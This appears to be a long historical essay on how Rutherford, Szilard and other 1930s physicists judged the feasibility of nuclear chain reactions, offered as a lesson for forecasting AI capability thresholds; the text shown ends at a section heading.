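# What physicists' early misjudgments of the nuclear chain reaction teach about forecasting AI capability thresholds

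## Chain reactions, thresholds and what "feasible" means

In the 1930s physicists knew that the atomic nucleus held far more energy than any chemical fuel, but they disagreed about whether anyone would ever put that energy to use, and several of the most eminent doubted it. On 2 December 1942 a group in Chicago started the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, and less than three years later the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. A chain reaction is a process in which each event causes further events of the same kind. A nuclear chain reaction dies away if each fission causes fewer than one further fission on average, and grows by itself if each causes more than one. The long absence of a self-sustaining reaction was therefore poor evidence that one would never happen.

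AI forecasters have a problem that looks similar. They try to predict when AI systems will reach a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a system can do something of consequence that earlier systems could not. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and deployment controls. These controls take time to build, so developers need to know in advance when a threshold is likely to be reached. How much the physicists' experience can teach forecasters depends on how alike the two cases are, which is hard to judge without a little physics.

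### Nuclei, neutrons and fission

An atom has a small central nucleus, made of protons and neutrons, surrounded by electrons (definitions here follow the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Full-Text Glossary*). Protons have a positive electric charge, and neutrons have none. The number of protons determines the element, and every uranium nucleus has 92. Atoms of the same element can have different numbers of neutrons, and these variants are called isotopes. Natural uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235, where the number in each name is the total of protons and neutrons in the nucleus. Although uranium-235 is rare, it matters most because it is the isotope that slow neutrons split.

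A nucleus repels protons but not neutrons, which makes neutrons good projectiles. When a uranium nucleus absorbs a neutron, it may stretch, narrow in the middle and break into two large fragments. Otto Frisch, one of the two physicists who first explained this process, took its name, fission, from a biologist colleague who used the word for cell division. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a history of how scientists and the press reacted to the discovery, gives the energy of a single fission as about 200 million electron volts. The most energetic chemical reactions involve only a few electron volts. Each fission also releases an average of about 2.5 neutrons, which can split other nuclei.

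A chain reaction is difficult to achieve mainly because neutrons can be lost before they cause another fission. A neutron may escape through the surface of the uranium, or the uranium or an impurity may absorb it without splitting. Henry Smyth, the physicist who wrote the US government's 1945 history of the bomb project, described these losses as competing with fission in the chapter *Statement Of The Problem*, hosted by the Nuclear Weapon Archive. The chain reaction runs if the surplus of neutrons from fission is larger than the losses.

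A larger lump of material loses a smaller share of its neutrons by escape, because neutrons escape at the surface while fission happens throughout the volume, and a larger lump has less surface relative to its volume. The critical mass is the smallest amount of a given material, in given conditions, that sustains a chain reaction. Extra size does not reduce the share lost to absorption, because absorption also happens throughout the volume. If the material absorbs too many neutrons, no amount of it will sustain a chain reaction.

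### The multiplication factor

Physicists sum up the competition in one number, the multiplication factor k, which is the average number of new events that each event causes. For a reactor, the University of Idaho's textbook chapter *Neutron multiplication factor* defines k as the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. The reaction dies out if k is below 1, holds steady if k is exactly 1, and grows if k is above 1.

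A chain reaction that starts with 100 neutrons and gets no more from outside will have 100 × k¹⁰⁰⁰ neutrons after 1,000 generations. That is about 0.004 of a neutron, or practically none, if k is 0.99, and about 2.1 million if k is 1.01. *CANDU Fundamentals* (2004), a training text for a Canadian type of reactor, compares this growth to compound interest. In its worked example, 100 generations take about a tenth of a second, so at that pace 1,000 would take about one second.

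The power output of a uranium pile reveals very little about k while k is below 1. A few stray neutrons are always present in practice, and the pile multiplies them to a modest steady level. *Subcritical Multiplication Factor*, a page from a U.S. Department of Energy handbook on reactor theory, gives this level as the supply of neutrons per generation divided by (1 − k). With a supply of 100, the level is 250 when k is 0.6 and 1,000 when k is 0.9. Raising k that far might take years of work on purer materials, and a neutron counter inside the pile would clearly register the increase. Anyone waiting for useful energy would still see no change, because a single watt requires 31 billion fissions every second, according to *CANDU Fundamentals*.

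The rule fails at k = 1 because it divides by zero. The number of neutrons no longer settles at a steady level, and above 1 it keeps growing until something stops it. The first signs can still be faint. The Chicago reactor of 1942 reached a k of 1.0006, according to the Nuclear Museum, and its builders limited it to half a watt on the first day.

A chain reaction is thus a threshold phenomenon, an outcome that stays near zero until a governing quantity, here k, passes a particular value, and then changes sharply. The governing quantity can move steadily toward that value for years while the outcome stays near zero.

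### From the neutron to the bomb

The dates below come from Badash and colleagues and from the American Institute of Physics, in AIP's *Nuclear energy chronology*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1932 | James Chadwick identifies the neutron at the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge. |
| September 1933 | Ernest Rutherford, head of the Cavendish and the leading nuclear physicist of the day, calls talk of using atomic energy with present means and knowledge "moonshine". |
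| Spring 1934 | Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist and refugee in London, files the first of several British patent applications, which cover a neutron chain reaction among other ideas. |
| December 1938 | Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, find barium in uranium that they have bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Frisch explain the result as fission. |
| 2 December 1942 | Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago starts the first self-sustaining chain reaction. |
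| July and August 1945 | The United States tests a bomb in New Mexico on 16 July, then destroys Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August. |

Rutherford made his remark just over nine years before the Chicago reactor ran, and for more than half of that time nobody knew that fission existed. Fermi's group in Rome had split uranium in 1934 but mistook the products for new elements heavier than uranium.

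### Three questions in one word

A physicist in the 1930s who said that atomic energy was or was not feasible might have been addressing whether it was physically possible, whether known methods could achieve it, or whether people could achieve it by a given date. The same physicist could answer these three questions differently without contradiction, and each requires its own kind of evidence.

Robert Millikan, who led the California Institute of Technology, came close to saying that nature made a catastrophe impossible. In 1927 a bishop had jokingly proposed that physicists and chemists stop work for ten years. Millikan dismissed the fears behind such ideas, saying that the creator had made the world foolproof and that man was powerless to do it any titanic physical damage. He had evidence that only the heavy elements release energy when they disintegrate, and that these make up less than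 one percent of all matter. Badash and colleagues point out that even one percent of the earth's crust is a very large amount of material, and that Millikan also ignored fusion, the joining of light nuclei.

Shortly before the discovery of fission, H. C. Dickinson of the U.S. National Bureau of Standards distinguished between what was physically possible and what available tools could achieve. Dickinson classed the use of atomic energy as "possible, but unattainable practically", arguing that particle accelerators, the machines physicists used to bombard nuclei, were too inefficient.

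Others had no doubt that atomic energy could be harnessed and considered when it would happen. The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote in 1922 that people would inevitably gain control of it, perhaps in the near future and perhaps after a century. In 1924 the British biochemist J. B. S. Haldane also expected success, but only after travel to the moon. He was right that it could be done but wrong about the order, since the Chicago reactor came some 27 years before astronauts landed on the moon in 1969.

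If nature forbids something, no method will ever achieve it. If it is only beyond the methods known today, a forecaster who concludes that it won't happen by some later date must also give reasons to think nobody will find a better method before then. Knowing that nature allows something doesn't tell us when it will happen, as Vernadsky's range shows.

The two kinds of question remained mixed for some time after the discovery of fission. By the summer of 1940, Smyth wrote, physicists could state the problem fairly clearly but could not yet decide whether anyone would ever obtain a chain reaction. That was largely a question about nature, because it depended on how often uranium absorbs neutrons without splitting. It was also partly a question about means. The Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* reproduces a list of urgent questions from that summer, including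 whether the project could get enough sufficiently pure material. American producers had made no more than a few grams of uranium metal by then. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) recounts that physicists began to measure k a year later, still without knowing whether they could ever bring it above 1.

In the summer of 1940, people working on the problem thought that about a year and $100,000 would be enough to find out whether a chain reaction would sustain itself in a pile of uranium and graphite. The U.S. Department of Energy dates the study of such piles from July 1941, and the answer came 17 months later. The time estimate was fairly close counted from the start of the work, but as a forecast from 1940 it was more than a year too short, because it left open when the work would begin. Smyth noted that time and money depended on policy decisions as well as on unknown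 science. The cost estimate was further off, if the builders' standing joke about spending a million and a half dollars had the figure right.

The Chicago reactor showed that a controlled chain reaction was physically possible. For a bomb, it gave only confidence that no natural law was likely to stand in the way, as Badash and colleagues put it. It left nearly all the engineering for large-scale power still to do. Smyth compared the gap between a controlled chain reaction and a large power source or an explosive to the gap between discovering fire and manufacturing a steam locomotive. A forecast of "atomic energy" could therefore be right about one of these achievements and wrong by decades about another.

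### Terms from forecasting

A capability threshold is somewhat like the height at which a small child can reach a door handle. The child grows a little each month, but the door stays shut until the child can reach the handle and leave the room. The child's height is easy to measure, and a parent who measures it has some warning.

AI developers use "threshold" to mean a level of capability that they choose in advance. By Anthropic's definition, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a model reaching that level signals a meaningful rise in risk under the existing safeguards and a need to upgrade them. A model reaches one such level if it can do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works entirely remotely. Unlike the critical value of k, which is physically fixed at 1, these thresholds are set by people and mostly described in words. The same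 evaluation scored Anthropic at 25 percent on how well it states its thresholds in numbers.

Regulators have set thresholds based on the amount of computation used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* describes this as a proxy for capability. A model just above the threshold may be no more capable than one just below it.

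Two more terms, reference class and base rate, come from forecasting by past cases. A commuter who wonders whether the 8:10 train will be late tomorrow can check how it ran on the last twenty weekdays. Those mornings are the reference class, the past cases a forecaster treats as similar to the one being forecast. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that class. If the train was late on four of the twenty mornings, the base rate is one in five, and without other information that is a sensible forecast for tomorrow. The choice of class can matter more than the counting. After heavy snow, the commuter would do better to look only at snowy mornings, but if the line has never run in snow, there are no such cases to use.

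## Rutherford's 1933 dismissal: extrapolating from known processes

Rutherford made his "moonshine" remark on 11 September 1933 in Leicester, while opening a discussion of atomic transmutation, the changing of one element into another, at the annual meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Nobody was better qualified to discuss it. In 1919 he had published the first experiment in which anyone deliberately transmuted an element, by firing alpha particles (helium nuclei) at nitrogen.

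The press had been excited about atoms for more than a year. In the spring of 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, who worked under Rutherford at the Cavendish, had split lithium nuclei with protons from an accelerator. Some newspapers promised an end to manual labour. Others were nervous, and New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest* cites a Sunday Express headline saying that the atom was split but the world was still safe. Badash and colleagues think irritation at such speculation probably prompted Rutherford's remark. Reporters relied on the Association's meetings for science news, so he could be sure of a wide audience.

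### The surviving wordings

The surviving versions of the remark differ in an important way, which is whether they limit the claim to the methods of 1933. The Times reported the speech the next day, and the physics blog post *Advent calendar #23* (2011) reproduces the passage. On 16 September, Nature published *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a summary of the whole discussion signed "A. F." Today in Science History's *Moonshine Quotes* credits another version to both The Times and the New York Herald Tribune, but it doesn't match the Times passage, so it more likely comes from the Associated Press story that the Herald Tribune printed. Badash and colleagues quote the version with the clearest qualifier.

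| Version | Wording | Limit on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The Times, 12 September | "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy" | Refers to "these processes" |
| Nature, 16 September | "the merest moonshine" | None |
| Probably the Associated Press | "Anyone who expects a source of power from transformation of these atoms" | At most the word "these" |
| Badash and colleagues | "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" | Present means and present knowledge |

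The Times passage does not mention present knowledge, but it concerns only one way of getting energy, the bombardment discussed at the meeting. Rutherford set the same limit in a radio lecture that autumn, when he saw little prospect of a new source of power "by these processes", according to the Hokitika Guardian (1933), a New Zealand newspaper. Whatever his exact words in Leicester, he was probably talking about the methods available at the time.

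Some newspapers had dropped that limit within two days. According to a cable from London, Rutherford had announced that experiments proved the hopes of releasing the atom's energy to be moonshine. The Otago Daily Times ran it as *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), under the heading "A theory exploded", and the Stratford Evening Post as *Splitting the Atom* (1933), under "Scientists' hopes blasted". The cable also wrongly credited physicists with splitting the atom into at least 80 constituents, apparently garbling Rutherford's remark that chemists had identified some eighty elements.

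### The energy balance

A proton that enters a lithium nucleus can split it into two helium nuclei, which fly apart with a combined energy of about 17 million electron volts. At Leicester, Cockcroft and Walton described an apparatus that gave each proton up to 700,000 electron volts. When a proton with that maximum energy split a nucleus, it therefore released about 24 times the energy it had brought.

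But nearly all the protons missed. Badash and colleagues, describing a lecture that Rutherford gave in 1936, put the success rate at one proton in 100 million. Accelerating 100 million protons to 700,000 electron volts takes 70 trillion electron volts, and the one successful reaction releases 17 million. The experimenters got back about one four-millionth of the energy they put into the beam, before counting losses in the machine.

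The success rate depends on how fast the protons are moving. Badash and colleagues mention protons of 20,000 and of one million electron volts in the same passage, without saying which their success rate applies to. It cannot apply to both, because they also note that the faster protons cause far more transmutations. The New York Times' *Atom Torn Apart, Yielding 60% More Energy Than Used* (1932) gave a better rate, one success in 10 million. (The 60 percent in the headline can only refer to the successful shots.) At that rate, with protons of 700,000 electron volts, the experimenters would have recovered about one part in 400,000 of the energy they put in. Even if the 20,000-volt protons had succeeded once in 100 million tries, which is surely too generous, the return would have been less than one part in 100,000.

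Rutherford was right about this process on any of these figures. It would have broken even only if one in every 24 of the 700,000-volt protons had split a nucleus, about four million times the rate he gave. A stronger beam would not have helped, because doubling the number of protons doubles both the energy used and the number of nuclei split. Faster protons hit nuclei more often, but each one takes more energy to accelerate.

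Rutherford had also seen low yields before. In 1925 Patrick Blackett, a younger colleague at the Cavendish, photographed about 420,000 tracks of alpha particles passing through nitrogen and found eight disintegrations (Kragh, 2012, *Rutherford, Radioactivity, and the Atomic Nucleus*). In both the old method and the new one, almost every projectile failed to disintegrate a nucleus.

### What the calculation left out

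The calculation assumes that each nucleus split requires a new projectile supplied from outside. The energy released is then proportional to the energy spent, and the only way to improve the balance is to waste fewer projectiles. The multiplication factor k was practically zero because the helium nuclei from one split lithium nucleus hardly ever split another, and a better accelerator would not have changed that.

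A chain reaction needs an outside source only for its first few projectiles, so the success rate of an accelerator hardly matters. MacGregor (2011) notes in *Ernest Rutherford* that the moonshine remark is true of a single reaction but not of a chain reaction. Rutherford's evidence put a limit on what bombardment with charged particles could yield, but it did not apply to a process that supplied its own projectiles, which nobody had yet observed in a nucleus.

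Rutherford did not overlook the neutron. He had suggested in 1920 that it might exist, twelve years before Chadwick found it, and according to Nature's summary, his Leicester speech predicted that it would be a powerful weapon of research. But the known way to get neutrons was to fire alpha particles at light elements such as beryllium, and most of the alpha particles also missed the nuclei. On the evidence of 1933, using neutrons would therefore still have taken more energy than it released.

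The evidence also came mostly from light elements. Cockcroft and Walton had split lithium, boron and fluorine. Mark Oliphant, also at the Cavendish, told the meeting that protons below 220,000 electron volts had no appreciable effect on heavy elements. Uranium, with its highly charged nucleus, was about the least promising target for an accelerator. Yet measurements of nuclear masses were already good enough to show that splitting a heavy nucleus would release energy. Badash and colleagues found no sign that anyone speculated about doing it.

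With its qualifier, Rutherford's remark was a correct statement about 1933 and hardly a forecast. It gave no date, and it stopped applying as soon as someone discovered a better process. Most people who cared about atomic energy wanted to know whether it was coming, and they took his statement about current methods as an answer. Rutherford did little to discourage them. Badash and colleagues describe him as believing that the nucleus would remain a sink of energy rather than a reservoir, which goes well beyond the arithmetic.

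### The earlier optimists

Frederick Soddy, a chemist who worked with Rutherford in Montreal at the start of the century, had been predicting atomic energy for three decades. The two had shown that radioactive elements turn into other elements and give off energy as they do so. In 1903 they estimated that a gram of radium releases at least 15,000 calories a year, and radium goes on releasing energy for centuries. Soddy concluded that the earth was a storehouse of explosives that might need only a suitable detonator. About twelve years later he wrote that the energy was there but that people did "not yet" know how to release it.

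H. G. Wells used the idea in his novel *The World Set Free* (1914), in which people learn to control the rate of radioactive decay and build atomic bombs. Rutherford responded that April in lectures to the U.S. National Academy of Sciences. He said the prospect did not look at all promising at the time, because radioactive decay was spontaneous and every attempt to change its rate had failed.

Soddy and Wells correctly predicted that people would release atomic energy, though Rutherford was right that their method would not work. The Chicago reactor used fission, which neither Soddy nor Wells had thought of, rather than speeding up the decay of radium or uranium. Soddy identified what was missing when he contrasted radioactivity with chemical explosives: the break-up of one radioactive atom does not set off the next. He had good evidence that atoms stored energy, but none about how or when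 anyone would release it.

The same kind of reasoning could easily produce predictions that did not come true. In 1922 Francis Aston, who measured atomic masses at the Cavendish, calculated that turning the hydrogen in a pint of water into helium would release enough energy to drive the liner Mauretania across the Atlantic and back. The physics was sound, but a century later no ship runs on fusion. The optimists' method does not deserve much credit just because one of the possible routes worked.

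Rutherford's own doubts also dated back at least to 1923. In an interview that year, reprinted from the Manchester Guardian in the Evening Star's *The Power of the Atom* (1923), he acknowledged that uranium and thorium gave off energy spontaneously, but thought the other elements had reached a final equilibrium. By the time he spoke in Leicester, a decade of new experiments, including the first accelerator and the discovery of the neutron, had not changed his general view.

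### Agreement and dissent, 1933 to 1936

The Associated Press collected reactions from American scientists. I. I. Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, agreed with Rutherford, as did two chemists, Victor La Mer of Columbia and Samuel Lind of the University of Minnesota. All three accepted the technical limits that Rutherford had cited. Those limits were real, but the scientists' agreement was not independent evidence about processes that none of them had seen.

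Two physicists dissented, for different reasons. Ernest Lawrence, who had invented the cyclotron, a circular accelerator, at Berkeley, was not certain of success but called the problem "purely a matter of marksmanship", and he intended to keep raising the share of particles that hit a nucleus. He was optimistic about the same process that Rutherford had ruled out, and the energy balance shows how far Lawrence had to go. H. H. Sheldon of New York University refused to believe that physicists had finished discovering fundamental principles. He was right, and he had found the gap in Rutherford's argument, which is that a limit on known methods need not apply to unknown ones. But the same objection could be made to any pessimistic claim in any science, so it gave no indication of when the missing discovery would come, or whether there was one to make.

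Lev Landau, a Soviet theorist, did better than either in 1934. Asked whether nuclear energy was science fiction, he replied that it seemed to be with charged particles, but that if someone found a reaction that neutrons started and that released more neutrons, "one is all set". Landau accepted Rutherford's conclusion about accelerators but named the discovery that would overturn it. This gave physicists a specific reaction to look for, though Landau could not say whether it existed. The moonshine remark had bothered Szilard, who was by then filing patents on the same idea.

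Most prominent scientists remained pessimistic. When Albert Einstein visited Pittsburgh in December 1934, a newspaper headline announced that he had "spiked" the hope of atomic energy. In 1935 the astronomer Arthur Eddington considered its practical use only a dream for idle moments. Frédéric Joliot-Curie was more optimistic. In his Nobel lecture that year, he predicted that scientists would achieve explosive nuclear transformations, "veritable chemical chain reactions", but he based this on the general progress of science and did not name a reaction that would do it.

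In January 1936 Niels Bohr, perhaps the leading theorist of the nucleus, told the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences that much more violent impacts than anyone could yet produce might make a nucleus throw out several particles or explode entirely. He did not think this would lead to usable energy, and he went further than Rutherford by adding that the goal seemed more remote the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions. Bohr was extrapolating from the direction of research, whereas Rutherford had extrapolated from the yield of one method. That direction was misleading because the discoveries so far had mostly revealed obstacles, which a single discovery of another kind could make irrelevant. Fermi had split uranium two years earlier without realising he had done so, and it had not required a violent impact.

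### Whether Rutherford hedged

Some evidence suggests that Rutherford took atomic energy more seriously than his public dismissals imply. In 1903 he joked to a colleague that a proper detonator might set off a wave of disintegration through all matter. In a public talk in 1916 he said he hoped nobody would learn to release the energy until people had learned to live in peace. Around 1930, at a Royal Society social event, he approached Maurice Hankey, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, and told him that work on nuclear transformations might someday matter to the country's defence.

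Hankey believed that Rutherford had a real intuition. Badash and colleagues are less sure and allow that the remark may have been idle chatter. The neutron had not yet been discovered, so Rutherford can hardly have had a workable method in mind. A scientist can also think an outcome unlikely but worth mentioning to a defence official because its consequences would be so large.

Rutherford's January 1936 lecture for the bicentenary of James Watt's birth is better evidence. He repeated his case against accelerators but was more open about neutrons. Fermi's group had found that slow neutrons were far better than fast ones at causing transmutations, and Rutherford said this opened up new possibilities if someone could find a way to produce slow neutrons in quantity "with little expenditure of energy". Fission later met most of that condition, although it releases fast neutrons, which a reactor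 like the one in Chicago has to slow down. Rutherford had identified the obstacle fairly exactly, but he did not predict that anyone would overcome it.

In a 2011 paper quoted in *Advent calendar #23*, the historian John Jenkin makes the much stronger claim that Rutherford knew neutrons might provide a way to harness nuclear energy, and that his later negative statements were part of "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" the prospect of a terrible new weapon. MacGregor reports a milder view from the physicist Jim Al-Khalili, who points to Rutherford's close interest in the work of Fermi and Bohr and to comments showing he knew it might be possible to extract energy from atoms.

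Al-Khalili's view is easy to accept, and the evidence for Jenkin's is thinner. Rutherford's fear of such a weapon was genuine, but he had voiced it in public in 1916, which fits poorly with a policy of concealment. The Watt lecture fits even less well, because a man trying to hide the prospect would hardly have pointed a public audience toward the most promising route. In an earlier private letter, where he had less reason to pretend, he told a friend that he slept soundly because anything of the kind would have happened long ago on so old a planet. Nor is a hidden motive needed to explain the 1933 dismissal, since the known processes used far more energy than they released. Jenkin could still be right that dread of a weapon sharpened Rutherford's tone. Rutherford never explained the remark in light of fission, because he died in October 1937, fourteen months before its discovery.

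## Szilard's patent: the right idea without the material

Leo Szilard was not yet a nuclear physicist when he read about Rutherford's speech. He had left Germany that spring and spent his first months in London helping other refugee scholars find posts. Once that work could run without him, he considered moving into biology. He had read *The World Set Free*, Wells's novel about atomic bombs, in 1932, but recalled in *Reminiscences* (1968) that he had regarded it as nothing but fiction.

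### The street corner

Szilard thought about the "moonshine" remark as he walked around London. By his account, he stopped for a red light on Southampton Row, and as he crossed the road it occurred to him that if neutrons could split some element, and it released two neutrons for each one it absorbed, a large enough mass of it would sustain a chain reaction. Rutherford's energy balance did not apply to such a process.

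The usual date for Szilard's idea is 12 September 1933, the morning after the speech. The historian Lisa Jardine points out in *A Point of View* that Szilard gave two accounts. In one he had the idea as soon as he read the report in The Times, and in the other he fretted for weeks first, which would put the idea in early October. Jardine prefers October, partly because Szilard said a heavy cold had kept him from attending the speech, but she calls that date surmise.

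Szilard's memory is not much help, because he was careless with dates. When he dictated the story more than 25 years later, he placed Rutherford's meeting in "August or September or October". He also remembered leaving Germany a few days after the Reichstag fire of 27 February, but dated the train to about 1 April. The corner is uncertain too. UC San Diego's *Szilard and the Idea of a new bomb* puts it at High Holborn and adds that nobody knows the exact crossing, while the best-known popular account puts him at Russell Square, at the other end of the street.

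A visit to Cambridge gives some further support to a later date. Badash and colleagues describe how Szilard went to the Cavendish and proposed a two-stage chain reaction using charged particles. Alpha particles would knock protons out of light elements, and the protons would split lithium into more alpha particles. Rutherford, who knew how rarely either step succeeded, was so astonished that he complained to the first person he met in the corridor, Kenneth Bainbridge, a visiting physicist from Harvard. Szilard told his friend Edward Teller that Rutherford had thrown him out. In Teller's recollection for Web of Stories, the rejection annoyed Szilard so much that he took out a patent.

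Badash and colleagues suggest that the failure in Cambridge may have turned Szilard's thoughts from charged particles to neutrons. If so, he cannot have had the neutron idea on the morning after the speech. But they do not date the visit, so the order of events is a guess. The earliest firm evidence of the idea is a patent application Szilard filed on 12 March 1934.

### What Szilard patented

Szilard filed several more applications over the next few months and a complete specification in April 1935. These filings led to two British patents, both titled "Improvements in or relating to the Transmutation of Chemical Elements". Number 440,023 covers ways to make elements radioactive with neutrons, and number 630,726 covers the chain reaction. The Patent Office accepted the second patent in March 1936 but did not publish it until 28 September 1949.

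Szilard had asked for the secrecy himself. He later explained that he wanted it because a working chain reaction could set off violent explosions, and that he gave the patent to the Admiralty because English law allowed a secret patent only if the inventor assigned it to the government. He may also have wanted officials to read it. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, thought Szilard hoped the authorities would take enough interest to fund a test of the idea. He said this in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, which Katja Grace conducted in April 2014 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation.

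Uncharged particles carried Szilard's chain reaction. Each had about the mass of a proton or a multiple of it, and the ordinary neutron was one of them. He believed that heavier forms also existed, equivalent to two or four neutrons bound together. In the complete specification, he called it "essential" that two different forms take part. In his main example, a carbon nucleus absorbs a double neutron and releases a single one. A beryllium nucleus then absorbs the single neutron and releases a double one, which another carbon nucleus absorbs.

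Nobody had shown that double neutrons existed. Even if they did exist, each step in this example releases only one particle for each one it absorbs, so the multiplication factor k could not exceed 1, and any loss of particles would bring it below 1.

Szilard also described a chain that would grow, in which a beryllium nucleus absorbs one neutron and releases two. He chose beryllium because its nucleus can break up into two helium nuclei and a neutron, which together weighed less than the whole according to the published masses. Breaking it up should therefore have released energy. In a draft of the application, *Transmutation of chemical elements*, Szilard wrote that this conclusion depended on whether the accepted mass of beryllium, which Bainbridge had measured, was correct. The physicist Hans Bethe later discovered that the worst error was in the published mass of helium. Beryllium is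 stable, and splitting it uses energy.

In the draft, Szilard also imagined a hollow sphere of reacting material and worked out that its wall would have a critical thickness. Just below that thickness, the sphere could multiply the neutrons from a weak source a thousandfold. Above it, he wrote, one could produce an explosion. This is essentially the idea of critical mass, and it applies not only to beryllium but to any material that releases enough neutrons. Szilard had a theory of the threshold nearly five years before anyone knew of a material that could cross it.

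Szilard's application of March 1934 came closer to the truth than the patent that grew out of it. In a passage missing from the published version, he described "pure neutron chains", which would need only ordinary neutrons. They would be possible only in what he called a metastable element, one heavy enough to release energy when it broke into parts, and he gave uranium and thorium as examples.

Szilard was right about uranium, but for the wrong reason. He took it to be metastable because it emits alpha particles. Radium and polonium also emit them, yet nobody has built a reactor from either. Alpha emission shows that a nucleus is unstable, but not that a neutron will split it or that the split will release more neutrons.

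### The search for an element

Szilard needed someone to test his candidates, but few physicists were interested. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a U.S. Department of Energy history, describes him as relatively unknown in nuclear physics. He suggested to Blackett that they get a large mass of beryllium, which was very expensive, and see whether it would sustain a chain reaction. Blackett replied that such fantastic ideas would get nowhere in England, though perhaps they would in Russia. Szilard wrote to the industrialist Sir Hugo Hirst that physicists had conclusive arguments against new sources of energy for the present, but that they might be missing the point.

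He then decided to test all 92 elements. Since this would be boring, he planned to buy some apparatus and hire someone to go through them one by one. He put the cost at £2,000, about $10,000 at the time, and took the plan to Chaim Weizmann, the chemist and Zionist leader. Weizmann consulted the chemist Michael Polanyi, who thought the experiment worth doing. But Weizmann could not raise the money, as he told Szilard when they next met, after Hiroshima.

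In the summer of 1934 Szilard borrowed radium from St Bartholomew's Hospital in London. He and T. A. Chalmers of the hospital's physics department found that gamma rays from radium knock neutrons out of beryllium. The discovery gave Szilard a good source of slow neutrons and helped to establish him as a nuclear physicist, but the process was not a chain reaction, because the gamma rays had to keep coming from outside.

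### How much he foresaw

Wellerstein thinks that physicists who dismissed the patent before 1939 were being reasonable. He told Grace that Szilard had patented a device that depended on a nuclear phenomenon nobody knew to exist, and that no experiment supported Szilard's speculations about it. Szilard expected something more like artificial radioactivity than fission. In artificial radioactivity, which Irène and Frédéric Joliot-Curie had just discovered, a bombarded atom becomes radioactive and gives off particles. Wellerstein calls Szilard half crank and half visionary, and argues that the patent looks brilliant only to readers who ignore everything wrong in it.

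A Szilard researcher who had once tried to trace the official file on the patent told Wellerstein that he had undervalued it. The researcher argued that the idea of heavier forms of the neutron was respectable, because Rutherford had suggested it in 1920 along with the neutron itself. The mistake about beryllium came from the physicists who had measured the masses. Much of what looks like confusion in the specification may be good drafting, since inventors word their claims broadly to keep competitors out. The physicists who turned Szilard down had not read his applications, so they can hardly have objected to the details. The researcher thought they instead believed that atomic energy was impossible.

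Wellerstein answered that speculating about a particle is different from seeking a monopoly on a process that requires it. He regarded the mention of uranium as a coincidence and said his critic was picking the correct parts out of "the swamp of wrongness". The critic suspected the patent examiner was responsible for the removal of the passage on uranium, while Wellerstein thought Szilard had removed it himself.

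The reply is a convincing defence of Szilard's competence, since he mostly built on assumptions and measurements that respectable physicists accepted. But the device was still unworkable, and Wellerstein is right that nobody in 1934 had evidence for it. Szilard's plan to test every element was a much better proposal, because physicists did not have to believe in double neutrons to bombard each element with neutrons and see whether more came out.

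Szilard's search would have had a fair chance of success if it had reached uranium, though it is hard to be sure. Wellerstein doubts it, because Szilard was better at theory than at experiments and because Fermi's group had bombarded uranium without recognising fission. His critic draws the opposite conclusion from the Fermi episode, because Fermi's group studied the radioactive products, whereas Szilard would have been looking for neutrons, which uranium does release. On this view, Szilard's real mistake was to trust Fermi's account of uranium instead of testing the element himself. In March 1939, using a block of beryllium and radium obtained with borrowed money, Szilard and Walter Zinn needed one afternoon to see neutrons coming from uranium. They knew by then which element to test, but their neutron source was of a kind that Szilard and Chalmers had discovered in 1934.

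Other physicists had similar ideas. In 1934 Landau named nearly the same condition as Szilard, but the only source for this is Rudolf Peierls's recollection at a symposium whose proceedings appeared in 1979, so hindsight may have sharpened the wording. Joliot-Curie's prediction was recorded at the time, in his 1935 Nobel lecture, but it was vaguer and did not mention neutrons. In January 1939, the day after his group detected fission, John Dunning of Columbia University wrote in his notebook that he had considered a self-perpetuating neutron reaction "a main hope" since 1932–35. Szilard's claim is the best documented, because he wrote down the condition, the threshold and some candidate elements in 1934.

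### Withdrawal and reversal

Szilard made a conditional forecast that a chain reaction is possible if some element releases more neutrons than it absorbs. The reasoning was sound and applied unchanged to uranium. From it he could also work out which experiment mattered, which he could not have done from Soddy's confidence or Rutherford's arithmetic. But the forecast gave no estimate of how likely such an element was to exist, and it would have been just as correct if none had. He still wrote conditionally in 1936, when he tried again to persuade Rutherford and warned that misuse would be very hard to prevent if chain reactions "could be brought about" and became widely known in the next few years.

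Szilard's last candidate was indium, which he studied after moving to the United States in 1938. Indium bombarded with neutrons produced more radioactive isotopes than it should have, and he wondered whether the neutrons were splitting its nuclei. Two weeks of experiments in Rochester, New York, gave him another explanation. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty asking to withdraw the patent, because he could not make the process work.

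That was true, but it was weak evidence about chain reactions in general. He had studied only a few of the 92 elements closely, and uranium was not one of them, although he had named it in his first application. In his memoir *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard* (1974), the physicist Anderson, who worked with both men, dates Hahn and Strassmann's discovery of fission to 22 December, the day after Szilard's letter.

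Szilard heard about fission in January 1939 from the physicist Eugene Wigner, whom he was visiting in Princeton. He saw immediately that the two fragments would have too many neutrons for their charge and ought to release some. On 26 January he cabled London to disregard his letter. He recognised what fission might mean so quickly because he had been thinking about the condition for five years, but this gave him a lead of days at most. Fermi had independently thought of the same possibility before Szilard could reach him.

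## Judgments in 1939, after fission was known

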